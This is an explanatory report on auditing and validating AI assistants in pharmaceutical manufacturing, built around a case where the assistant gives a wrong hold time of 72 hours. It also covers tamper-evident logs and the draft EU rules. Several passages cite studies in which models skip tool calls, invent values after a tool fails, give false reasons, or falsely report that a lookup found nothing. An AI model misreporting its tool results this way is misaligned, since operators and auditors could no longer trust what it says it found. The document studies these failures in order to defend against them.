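*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested what models do when a tool's result contradicts what they probably remember, as when a database returns 48 to a model inclined to guess 72. Nineteen models each received 750 such tasks in fields such as medicine and finance. The best one called the tool and used its result properly in 86.33% of cases. Nearly all of them failed most often by skipping the tool, which happened in 11.8% to 28.5% of cases. Seventeen models called the tool and then ignored its result in less than 6% of cases, while the two Llama 3.1 models did so in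 11.2% and 30.4%. Models invented additions to the result in 2.4% of cases or less. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) also found that leaving out a needed tool was the most frequent error in choosing tools.

A model that skips a lookup can give a badly wrong answer. *Grid-Mind* (2026), which describes an assistant for connecting new equipment to the power grid, reports that DeepSeek-R1 gave a capacity of about 127 megawatts for a connection point with a verified limit of 3.9 megawatts, without running the simulation. This failure is easy to detect because the log contains no call. The drug maker can withhold any hold time that doesn't follow a lookup, and some model interfaces let developers force a lookup.

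Models also invent values when a lookup fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for not answering. The rate depended almost entirely on how the tool reported the failure. When the result had the status "error", the model always reported the problem honestly. When the status was "ok" but the word "redacted" replaced the value, 45.3% of responses were dishonest.

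Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a separate line before its answer reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) also links a required evidence format to far fewer unsupported claims. Sethi and colleagues expect that it would also help to mark every unusable result as an error before it reaches the model, but they have not tested this. For the drug maker, a lookup for a vessel that doesn't exist should return an error, not an empty result.

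A company that wants neither free text nor fixed sentences can check the numbers. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a World Bank protocol in which the model attaches a record's identifier to each number it writes. The program that displays the answer marks the number as verified only if it matches the record under a stated rule, which could, for example, accept "two days" for 48 hours. Solatorio proves that no number can receive the mark without a matching record, even if the model writes the word "verified" itself. But models may fail to attach identifiers, and a correct number can appear in a wrong sentence. For example, "The vessel must stand for at least 48 hours" would pass if the record said 48 hours, even if the rest of the sentence were wrong.

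Some misstatements contain no number. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) lists false absence as a type of error, in which a tool returns results but the model reports that it found nothing. An operator who reads "There is no limit for this vessel" has no figure to question. A fixed sentence avoids this error because the software writes "no limit" only when the record contains no limit.

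### How errors add up

Suppose the assistant picks the right tool 99% of the time, fills in the right vessel number 97% of the time and reports the result correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole call succeeds in

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.941

or about 94% of cases, which leaves 59 failures in every 1,000 questions. Longer chains do worse. Ten steps that each succeed 98% of the time give about 82%, and the review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that models do fairly well on single calls but much worse on tasks that take several turns.

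Errors are often not independent, because a vague question such as "How long can it wait?" makes every step harder. With the same three rates, overall success is 97% if the errors all fall on the same questions and 94% if no two errors coincide. Overlap therefore raises overall success slightly above the product of the rates, but it also means that some operators get wrong answers much more often than others.

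The rates can also change after an earlier mistake. The company probably measured the 98% on lookups that returned a proper value. Of 1,000 questions, 30 lead to a lookup with the wrong vessel number. If the database returns an error for all 30, Sethi's results suggest that the model will report the failure and the operator will ask someone. If it returns an empty result marked "ok", the model might invent a limit in two or three cases, based on the 8.1% rate that Sethi and colleagues measured for empty results. If the wrong number belongs to another real vessel, the lookup succeeds and the model reports that vessel's limit, possibly in all 30 cases. The operator has a chance to notice the error if the answer names the vessel.

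The calculation also leaves out a stale record, which makes every answer wrong.

### Correcting the record

The data owner corrects the fact by changing 72 to 48 in one record. Every later lookup returns 48, however the operator phrases the question, so the company doesn't need new training examples or a new index. It still has to check for stored results, which may still contain 72. According to mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, the latest version of a widely used connection standard lets a server specify how long other software may reuse certain results. That period should be zero for a hold time.

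The database record is a copy of the limit in revision 7, the approved source. The change-control form for the procedure should therefore list the record among the items to update. If the record also includes the revision number, the nightly program that compares the index with the document system can check the record too.

### Asking what the database held on 10 March

An auditor who repeats the lookup on 20 March gets the value stored on that day. Suppose staff forgot to update the record, noticed on 12 March, and entered the 48-hour limit with effect from 1 March. The lookup now returns 48, so the database appears to have been correct on 10 March. The auditor needs to know which limit applied on 10 March (48) to determine whether the answer was wrong, and which limit the database held that day (72) to explain why.

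A database can answer both questions if it stores two periods for every limit: when the limit applies and when the database held that entry. The table might look like this after the correction on 12 March, with revision 6 in force since the previous June.

| Limit | Applies from | Applies until | Entered | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 1 June | Open | 1 June | 12 March |
| 72 hours | 1 June | 1 March | 12 March | Not replaced |
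| 48 hours | 1 March | Open | 12 March | Not replaced |

To find what the operator's lookup returned, the auditor takes the entries that existed on 10 March, which leaves only the first row. To find the right answer, the auditor takes the entries that exist now and picks the one that covers 10 March, which is the last row. The 2011 edition of the SQL standard defines tables that keep both periods, and many database products support at least part of it. Someone has to turn this on before the incident, because the database can't recover a value it has already overwritten. Saving the returned value and the time with every call is a simpler safeguard.

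People also ask the assistant about the past. If an inspector asks which limit applied to a batch made on 20 February, the right answer is 72, but a lookup that takes only a vessel number returns 48. The lookup also needs a date, and the software should fill in today's unless the question gives another. The model can't be relied on to notice that a value is for the wrong date. When Sethi's tool returned outdated or unavailable values marked "ok", the model gave a dishonest response in 18.6% of cases.

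### Whose call is it?

Every lookup runs under some account. The easiest arrangement is to give the assistant a single account, but the database log then shows "assistant" for every call, and the auditor can't tell which operator asked. The assistant may also reveal records that the operator has no right to see. The alternative is to pass on the operator's identity in a token, a temporary credential that records who the user is and what the software may do for them. The log can then record both the operator and the assistant, which meets the first ALCOA principle, that records be attributable.

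US standards for recording agents' actions are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a project on linking agents' actions to specific users and keeping records of what the agents did. Its open questions include how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources. The draft does not cover systems that only retrieve documents. Galluzzo (2026), one of its authors, said in the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that it drew more than 600 formal responses.

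The design of the lookup affects how much access the account needs. A free query requires permission to read whole tables, whereas an approved query requires permission to run only that query. None of the three designs needs permission to change data, so the account can be read-only, which prevents even a badly written query from altering the hold time.

Many assistants now connect to databases and other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for describing and calling tools. *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification* shows a request that contains the tool's name, its arguments and the identity of the software that sent it. This is most of what an auditor wants to know about the request, and it has the same form for every tool. The protocol's June 2025 change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025) tied authorization to OAuth, an established standard for access tokens, and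 required the calling software to state which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain it.

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, whose identifiers an auditor could have used to group the calls from one connection (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It instead specifies how to pass along tracing identifiers, which let monitoring tools follow a call from one system to the next. A server that needs to remember something between calls now returns an identifier, which the model has to copy into its next request. The identifier appears in the logged arguments, but the model can copy it incorrectly.

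MCP standardizes the messages but does not require anyone to keep them. Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* lists the protocol's logging feature as deprecated, meaning developers should stop relying on it. To explain the 72 later, the drug maker has to save each request and result itself, together with the operator's identity and the final answer.

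## How is one false answer reconstructed and explained?

An auditor needs more than a saved tool call. Suppose the drug maker's assistant combines all three methods. It runs with an adapter (a file of added weights) that the company trained in January, searches the company's documents, and can look up hold times in the database. On 10 March it answers 72 hours. An auditor who takes up the case on 20 March has to reconstruct what the model received and wrote, then find which component led to that answer.

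### What to store for each answer

| Item | What the log holds | Which methods need it |
|---|---|---|
| User and time | The operator's identity and role, the date, the time and the time zone | All |
| Exact input | The question and everything earlier in the same conversation | All |
| Instructions | The full text that the software places before every question, with its version | All |
| Base model | Supplier, name, dated version and any code by which the supplier identifies its setup | All |
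| Adapter | A hash of the file from training run 12 | Fine-tuning |
| Settings | Length limit, random seed and temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token | All |
| Retrieved passages | Their full text and order, each with its document, revision and effective date | Retrieval |
| Tool calls | Tool and version, arguments, result, time and account, or a note that no call took place | Tool use |
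| Output | The text as the model wrote it and as the operator saw it, and whether the software reused a stored answer | All |
| Human approval | Who checked the answer before anyone acted on it, or a note that nobody did | All |

A system that relies on fine-tuning alone needs the shortest log, but that log is the least useful for explaining a false answer. It identifies the adapter, and the auditor has to consult the dataset register to find out what the adapter was trained on. With retrieval and tool use, the log itself contains the text or value that the model received.

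Storage is rarely an obstacle. If a record takes 30 kilobytes and staff ask 2,000 questions a day, a year of records fills about 22 gigabytes.

### The events around the answer

This log doesn't show how revision 6 got into the search results or who approved the adapter. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers the system's whole life. Small pieces of software called emitters add a record for each event, such as a training run, evaluation, deployment or configuration change. People add records of approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations, such as a statement that the company holds a license for its training data. Each human record names the person who decided and gives the reason and scope.

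The core fields of every record are an identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the event type, the model, dataset and deployment concerned, free-form details, and two hashes. Because the identifiers stay the same throughout, an auditor can retrieve every recorded event for one deployment. For the invented case, the result might look like this:

| Date | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Fine-tuning starts and ends | Run 12, with its dataset, settings and seed |
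| 20 January | Approval | The quality director allows the adapter for questions about cleaning |
| 21 January | Deployment completed | The adapter goes into service |
| 10 March | Request and response | The operator's question and the answer |
| 20 March | Incident opened | The wrong hold time, and who is investigating |

The framework treats a search index as a versioned asset, so withdrawing revision 6 from the index on 1 March should have produced an event, but no such event was recorded. Either nobody withdrew the revision, or the update program doesn't send events.

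Software can also enforce rules on such a trail, like requiring approval before any deployment. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source library to show that the recording takes little extra code. They leave the question of whether auditors find the trail useful to future work. They also acknowledge that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another.

### How linked hashes reveal tampering

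A log is weak evidence if someone could have changed the 72 to 48 afterwards. The two hashes in each record make such a change visible. Any edit to a text changes its hash, as with the files in the dataset register. The logging software computes each record's hash from the record's content and the previous record's hash:

new hash = H(content of this record, previous hash)

In a toy version, each record contains only an answer in hours, and its hash is the remainder after dividing (31 × previous hash + answer) by 1,000, with 1 as the previous hash for the first record. The table shows the hashes for three answers before and after someone changes the first answer to 48.

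| Record | Answer | Stored hash | Hash if the first answer were 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 103 | 79 |
| 2 | 24 | 217 | 473 |
| 3 | 48 | 775 | 711 |

An auditor who recomputes the hashes finds 79 where the log has 103. If the forger also corrects the first hash, the second no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. The toy formula is easy to cheat because many answers give the same remainder. Ojewale's library uses SHA-256, a standard function, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

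The chain alone doesn't stop an administrator who can rewrite the whole file and recompute every hash after the change. Deleting the last few records also leaves a shorter chain in which every hash fits. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, but it can rule out truncation only if the auditor knows the latest hash from another source. The company can solve both problems by sending the latest hash to someone outside the technical team every night. If the quality unit has 775 on file and a rewritten log ends in 711, the mismatch exposes the change. Ojewale and colleagues suggest external timestamping services and digital signatures for the same purpose. Hashes can't reveal an event that the software never recorded, or a record that was false from the start.

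### What the rules require

The draft revision of the European annex on computerized systems, PIC/S's *Annex 11*, would make audit trail requirements much stricter for drug makers. Under the version in force, from the European Commission (2011), companies should consider, based on a risk assessment, building in a record of relevant changes and deletions. The draft would require the system to automatically log every manual user interaction, including who made a change, their role, the old and new values, and the date and time. The system would also have to prompt users for a reason when they change a value. No user could edit the trail. Only an administrator with no part in production could switch it off, and doing so would create an entry.

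The EU's AI Act covers a different set of systems. Its *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The table compares these rules with the framework.

| | Ojewale's framework | Draft Annex 11 | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log covers | Technical events and human decisions | What users do by hand | Events relevant to risks and to monitoring |
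| Reasons | In approvals and waivers | For every changed value | No explicit requirement |
| Protection | Linked hashes, optional signatures | No editing, and an entry if anyone switches the trail off | No explicit requirement |
| Review | Auditors verify, filter and compare records | Someone not involved in the work, normally before release of the batch | The organization using the system monitors it |
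| Retention | The organization records its own policy | Read-only for the whole retention period | At least six months |

Read literally, the draft annex's audit-trail rules leave a gap for assistants. They cover an employee who saves a file in a folder, but not the program that copies the file into the index at night, the search that finds it or the model that writes the answer. A drug maker could therefore satisfy every audit-trail clause and still be unable to reconstruct the 72. The draft's supplier rules help a little. If a service provider operates the system, the drug maker must be able to produce and explain the required documentation at its own site instead of referring an inspector to the provider.

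The AI Act will require organizations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Providers of these systems will have the same duty, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

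An assistant that answers questions about cleaning is probably not high-risk under the Act. Six months would also be too short a time to keep its answers, since the record of a batch made in March may have to be kept for five years. If an operator acted on an answer, it makes sense to keep that answer as long as the batch record.

Even a complete technical log may leave out what people did with the answer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and systems, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised, and that system logs miss these breakdowns. In the cleaning case, the log records the 72 but not whether the operator had doubts, asked a supervisor or had been told to trust the assistant, so the auditor still has to interview the operator.

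### Why a replay may give a different answer

With a complete log, the auditor can send the model the same input again, but the answer may differ. One reason is that the software chooses randomly among likely tokens. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token, though the output can still vary.

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins. If "72" and "48" are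 almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B at temperature zero in five batch arrangements. In three, the output matched that of the prompt run alone, but in a batch of eight it differed from the 58th token on. A test of one prompt can't show how often this happens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured such variation in token probabilities across several models and chips. The variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so an answer whose tokens all had probabilities near 1 should replay reliably.

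Engineers can remove this variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, but the server's throughput fell by about 61.5%. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the size and layout of the batch. Either method is practical for an auditor who replays a single case. If the server ran without such controls on 10 March, however, the replay will be repeatable but may not match the original answer.

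Changes at the supplier are a bigger problem. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that suppliers may put a new version behind the same model name without notice. OpenAI returns a fingerprint code with each answer to help customers notice changes. An auditor can see from a changed code that the system is different, but can't use the code to restore the old version. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to archive raw outputs, because neither temperature zero nor a fixed seed guarantees the same result.

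Once the supplier retires the base model, nobody can replay the answer, and the drug maker's adapter is useless without that model. The company can avoid this by running an open model and keeping its own copy. With a commercial supplier, continued access to the model depends on the contract. The draft Annex 11 calls for contracts to settle how new versions are released and whether the customer can test them first. The company could also ask for the old version to stay available for a fixed period.

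Privacy rules may leave the log without the input. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging metadata instead of raw text where possible, and their library stores hashes of requests and responses. A hash can prove that a saved question is genuine, but the company can't replay the question from the hash alone. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text in a separate store with strict access and put only its hash in the chain. The company can then delete an operator's question, if the law later requires it, without breaking the chain. It should add a random value to each text before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could test guesses such as "72 hours" against the hash.

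### When a document contradicts what the model learned

Suppose the log shows that revision 7 was in the model's input but the model still answered 72. The auditor might conclude that the weights overrode the document. How plausible this is depends on the model, the conversation and the instructions.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about books and films, and for each gave them a one-sentence document with a false answer, such as the wrong director. In one condition, the model saw the document before the question. In another, it answered first and saw the document in the next turn. For 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

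| Model | Document with the question | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed it almost every time. DeepSeek's 53.4% partly reflects answers that matched neither source, which made up a quarter of its responses in that condition.

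How well the model knew a fact mattered most after it had committed to an answer. At that point, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's answer for 94.6% of the least-known subjects and 71.0% of the best-known. Fine-tuning on hundreds of examples that give a hold time as 72 could make even a confidential value one the model knows well.

The second column shows a risk in long conversations. If an operator gets 72, objects and pastes in revision 7, some models will still answer 72. An auditor who replays only the last question would miss this, so the log needs the whole conversation. The log also needs the instructions, as the third column shows, because a line such as "use your own expertise if the documents seem wrong" could reverse the result.

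The test used one-sentence documents about facts unlike a cleaning limit, and newer versions of several of the models have since appeared. Other work suggests that such rates don't transfer well to other models, documents or question wordings. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models false statements about subjects such as capitals and company founders. Larger models relied more on memory. Replacing the single false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model follow the document more often, with a median increase of 19 percentage points. But changing only the wording of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by 80 points or more. The final stages of training, which turn a raw model into an assistant, reduced reliance on memory in the Qwen3 models and increased it in the Ministral Instruct models. Replaying the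 question on the supplier's next model may therefore give the wrong impression of the old one.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least persuasive on facts that change over time or that people dispute, and that these traits predicted a model's behavior better than the fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no effect from how often people had edited the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database. But those questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film, so the number of edits is a poor measure of whether the fact changed. A hold time that has gone from 96 to 72 to 48 hours over three revisions is more like the changeable facts in the first study, so an adapter trained on all three might make the model less likely to follow the current document.

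### Finding the faulty component

Since no general rate can settle one case, the auditor has to test the assistant itself. A workable order is as follows.

1. Copy the log, check its hashes, and stop any automatic deletion of the records.
2. Establish the right answer for 10 March from the document system, which gives 48 hours.
3. Look for faults that need no experiment. If the lookup returned 72 and the model repeated it, the database record is the likely cause. If the software reused a stored answer, the auditor has to find the original one.
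4. Replay the logged input at the logged settings, using the stored passages and tool results. Running the search or the lookup again would bring in today's index and database.
5. Change one component, replay the same number of times, and restore it before changing the next.
6. If no single change helps, change two components together.
7. After the repair, ask the operator's question again on the live system.

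The number of replays needed depends on how often the error occurs. If the model gives 72 only 5% of the time, 20 replays have about a 36% chance of missing it (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

In the invented case, the log shows that the input contained one passage each from revisions 6 and 7, and that the model made no lookup. The auditor runs 20 replays per condition.

| Condition | Answers of 72 | Answers of 48 |
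|---|---|---|
| As logged | 16 | 4 |
| Revision 6 passage removed | 1 | 19 |
| Adapter removed | 15 | 5 |

Removing the old passage nearly eliminates the error. If the passage made no difference, a drop from 16 errors to 1 or fewer would happen by chance about once in 900,000 tests. Removing the adapter changes almost nothing, but with only 20 replays, the adapter could still be adding up to about 30 percentage points to the error rate.

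The fault lies in the document collection, which still contained a withdrawn revision. Other patterns would point to a different source of error. Each row below gives how many of 20 answers were 72.

| As logged | Old passage removed | Adapter removed | Both removed | Likely source of the 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 1 | Not needed | The adapter |
| 16 | 2 | 3 | Not needed | The passage and the adapter acting together |
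| 16 | 15 | 16 | 1 | Either one, since each is enough by itself |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | 15 | The base model, the instructions or the earlier conversation |

An auditor who removed only one component at a time would confuse the last two rows and might clear both the passage and the adapter.

Removing a passage also shortens the input, which can affect the answer. Filling the gap with unrelated text can affect it too. When Fouilhé and colleagues put such text between the false statement and the question, some models followed the statement more often and others up to 39 points less often. Changing the passage's 72 to 40, as in the tests of faithfulness, avoids both problems.

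The auditor can now use the trail of events to find out why revision 6 was still there. Perhaps someone had kept a copy in a subfolder "for reference", and the update program read it every night. The skipped lookup also belongs in the findings. It didn't produce the 72, but a forced lookup could have prevented it.

The model still answered 72 in one of 20 replays without the old passage. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so deleting revision 6 from the index may not be enough. Before closing the case, the auditor should run several hundred more replays without the passage, and repeat them without the adapter if the model keeps answering 72.

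## Can these systems be validated like other computerized systems?

The auditor's several hundred replays test an assistant after it has misled an operator, but drug makers have to do most of their testing before anyone uses a system. This process, called validation, produces documented evidence that the system does what its intended use requires, and drug makers must keep that evidence current. A company can validate the index, the database and the log behind an assistant in the usual way. The model's text is harder to validate, and European inspectors have proposed keeping language models out of critical manufacturing uses.

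### Validation step by step

Validation starts with a description of the intended use that is specific enough to test, such as "tells trained operators in building 3 how long a mixing vessel may stand uncleaned." "Answers questions about cleaning" is too vague because it leaves out which vessels and users the assistant serves. The drug maker then turns the description into requirements, each specific enough that a test could show the system doesn't meet it. Under PIC/S's draft Annex 11, the drug maker has to approve these requirements whether it built the system, bought it or rents it as a service. A supplier may write the first version, but the drug maker must review it, adapt it and take ownership of it.

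The company then assesses what would happen if each requirement were not met, and tests most thoroughly where the harm would be greatest. Under the draft, a test must refer to a requirement to count towards validation. Part of the resulting table might look like this for the assistant.

| Requirement | Harm if it fails | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The answer gives the limit in force at the time of the question | Residue in the next batch | Several hundred questions, some asked just before and just after the midnight when revision 7 takes effect |
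| After a sticky product, the answer gives 24 hours | Residue in the next batch | Questions about every sticky product, by its official name and its shop-floor name |
| If the lookup fails, the answer gives no limit | An invented limit | 50 questions with the database disconnected |
| The log contains the exact input and answer | Nobody can explain a wrong answer | Comparison of the log with the screen for 20 answers |

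The midnight questions and the disconnected database are examples of boundary and negative testing, where the draft recommends extra attention. The last test works as it would for any software, since a logging program that records 20 answers correctly will almost certainly record the next one. The first test is different because a model can answer 300 question wordings correctly and fail on another.

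The company must finish the tests and approve the results before operators use the assistant. The draft allows conditional approval despite open defects if a documented assessment shows that they won't affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. A model that still sometimes answers 72 would not qualify.

Once the system is in use, staff record and assess every change under change control, and revalidate the system if a significant change could affect quality or safety. They also carry out periodic reviews to check whether the original evidence still fits the system and the way people use it. For example, operators in building 5 may have started asking the assistant about their vessels, although nobody tested it on those vessels.

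US guidance and industry practice also match validation effort to risk. In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalized guidance on software assurance for medical device makers. For functions whose failure would not endanger patients, the guidance allows unscripted testing, in which a knowledgeable tester tries the software out and records the result. GAMP 5, ISPE's widely used guide to computerized systems, distinguishes standard products, products that the customer configures, and custom programs, which need the most work. The drug maker's assistant combines all three. The base model is a standard product, the search is a configured one, and the adapter that the company trained in January is custom.

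### When the supplier holds the evidence

Drug makers often rely on a supplier's own testing. The draft Annex 11 allows this, but the drug maker remains fully responsible and, depending on the risk, has to audit the supplier or assess it thoroughly. The contract should cover these audits, incident reporting, the supplier's help during inspections and an exit strategy that leaves the drug maker in control of its data. The 2011 version, which the EU shares with PIC/S, already calls for formal agreements that state the supplier's responsibilities, and it applies the same requirement to a company's own IT department.

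In its comments on the draft, ISPE pointed out that in many outsourced activities the drug maker is accountable while the other party keeps the detailed evidence. With a base model, the drug maker has even less access to that evidence. The supplier may describe its quality system and publish test results without disclosing its training data, and it may not let each of its thousands of customers audit it. The drug maker then has to obtain most of its evidence by testing the finished assistant.

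### What the draft annex on AI would allow

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* would add rules for AI in good manufacturing practice (GMP) to those for other computerized systems. It covers only models that are static, meaning that they don't learn during use, and deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models therefore "should not be used in critical GMP applications", which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In other applications, qualified staff must make sure that the model's outputs suit their purpose.

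The hold-time question is probably critical if operators act on the assistant's reply, because a wrong answer can leave residue in a vessel. The company can fairly argue that the question isn't critical if the assistant only opens revision 7 at the right page.

For the models it covers, the draft requires an expert in the process to set acceptance criteria before testing begins. The criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The test data must represent the whole range of intended use, including rare cases, and be large enough for each subgroup. Several experts may have to check the correct answers independently. If the test data come from the same pool as the training data, the people who train the model must never have had access to them. The company must also record when and how often it used the test data. The draft discourages test questions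 written by generative AI. Most of the research on fine-tuning and retrieval depends on such questions, so a drug maker that follows the draft would have to collect its own from operators.

Even without the ban on language models, these rules would not be easy to meet. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, names four obstacles, which matter to different degrees for a hold time.

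He argues that a company can't prove its test data is independent, because it can't see what the supplier trained the model on. This is a serious problem for questions about published science, but much less so for questions about a confidential limit that changed after the base model's training ended. The company's own dataset register can also show that no test question went into the fine-tuning.

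The draft also calls for a record of the features that led to each decision in a critical application. Drapeau rightly objects that a model's account of its own reasoning is just more output. But in a retrieval system, the test that changes 48 to 40 in the documents gives better evidence of what led to an answer than any explanation from the model.

His third objection concerns confidence scores, which the draft would use to mark doubtful results as "undecided". The probability a model gives its next token doesn't measure whether the statement is true, and a model fine-tuned on revision 6 might give 72 a probability close to 1. The rule that withholds any number missing from the cited passage serves a similar purpose without a score.

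The last obstacle is the supplier's unannounced updates, which a customer can't put under change control. They affect any assistant that uses a hosted model, however the company adds its knowledge.

Requiring deterministic output gives less protection than it seems to. Engineers can make a language model repeat itself exactly, but a model that answers 72 every time is deterministic even if 72 is wrong. Operators also rarely type a question exactly as it appeared in the test, and deterministic output doesn't establish whether small differences in wording change the limit the model gives.

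### The argument for a risk-based rule

The draft drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a February meeting (EMA, 2026). At the meeting, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach, with the option of using language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators replied that they had no position yet.

By May, Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's inspectors' group, had told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group had to decide whether to stop asking if a model is deterministic or probabilistic. The group could instead consider the model's effect on product quality and patient safety, and how a company can reduce the risk.

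The EMA put the question to experts at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics of the open first day to speakers from industry associations. On the second day the drafting group reviewed the contributions in private. The event's page, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026), lists the questions, several of which concern guardrails (software that checks or limits what a model can output). The EMA asked what evidence would show that guardrails work, how they could stay effective when the underlying model changes, and how much human oversight a company would still need. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

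Supporters of a risk-based rule can point out that drug makers already control processes that vary. Drapeau's example is a potency test that uses living cells and never gives exactly the same result twice. Laboratories validate it by measuring the variation and setting limits on it. People also vary, and companies manage that with training, procedures and supervision. Drapeau adds that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI takes a related approach, with a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for one defined use.

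A language model is only partly comparable to a laboratory test. Repeated laboratory measurements scatter around a value, so a few dozen indicate how far off the next one is likely to be. A model that has answered 48 hundreds of times may answer 72 when the question is worded unusually, and that answer looks as reliable as the others. One of the EMA's questions concerns uses like this one, where a fault is hard to detect and could seriously harm a patient.

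A rule based on risk still seems better justified than one based on the type of model, because the danger depends on what people do with the answer. A fixed sentence filled in from a database is low-risk even if a language model picked the query, as long as the answer names the vessel so the operator can check it. But to follow such a rule, companies would have to estimate error rates that few have measured.

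The final text of Annex 22 is late. In February the EMA expected to publish it by the end of 2026, and *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) set a fourth-quarter target for sending it to the European Commission. The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, give "early 2027" as the publication date. On 25 November Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the annex as a work in progress.

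The general rules on validation are also changing. GMP Insiders' *PIC/S Issues PI 006-4 on Qualification and Validation, Effective 1 October 2026* reports that the inspectors' recommendations have grown from 26 to 49 pages. The European Commission plans to publish a revised Annex 15, the binding counterpart to these recommendations, in April 2028, according to ECA Academy's *Corrigendum*.

### Bank supervisors leave generative AI out

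US bank supervisors have neither banned language models nor said how to validate them. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the risk that a faulty or misused model leads a bank into bad decisions. The new guidance, SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

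Under the guidance, a bank validates a model by examining whether its design is sound, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring whether it keeps performing as conditions change. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank needs to use a model before validating it, the bank should tell the people involved what the model's limitations are and restrict or closely monitor its use. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get the model changed.

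A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". (Agentic systems carry out tasks in several steps, often by calling tools.) A bank's general risk management should determine the controls for both. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, although supervisors can act against unsafe practices.

A bank with a fine-tuned mortgage assistant, like the one Ojewale and colleagues describe, therefore has no specific standard to validate it against. The guidance on vendor models would still be useful. Vendors may withhold code, data and methods, so the bank should learn what it can about how they built the model and keep checking whether the results are accurate in its own use. Comparing outputs with outcomes is easy for a model that predicts loan defaults, because borrowers eventually repay or default. For an assistant,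 bank staff would instead have to check samples of its answers against the policies in force.

### How many test questions are enough?

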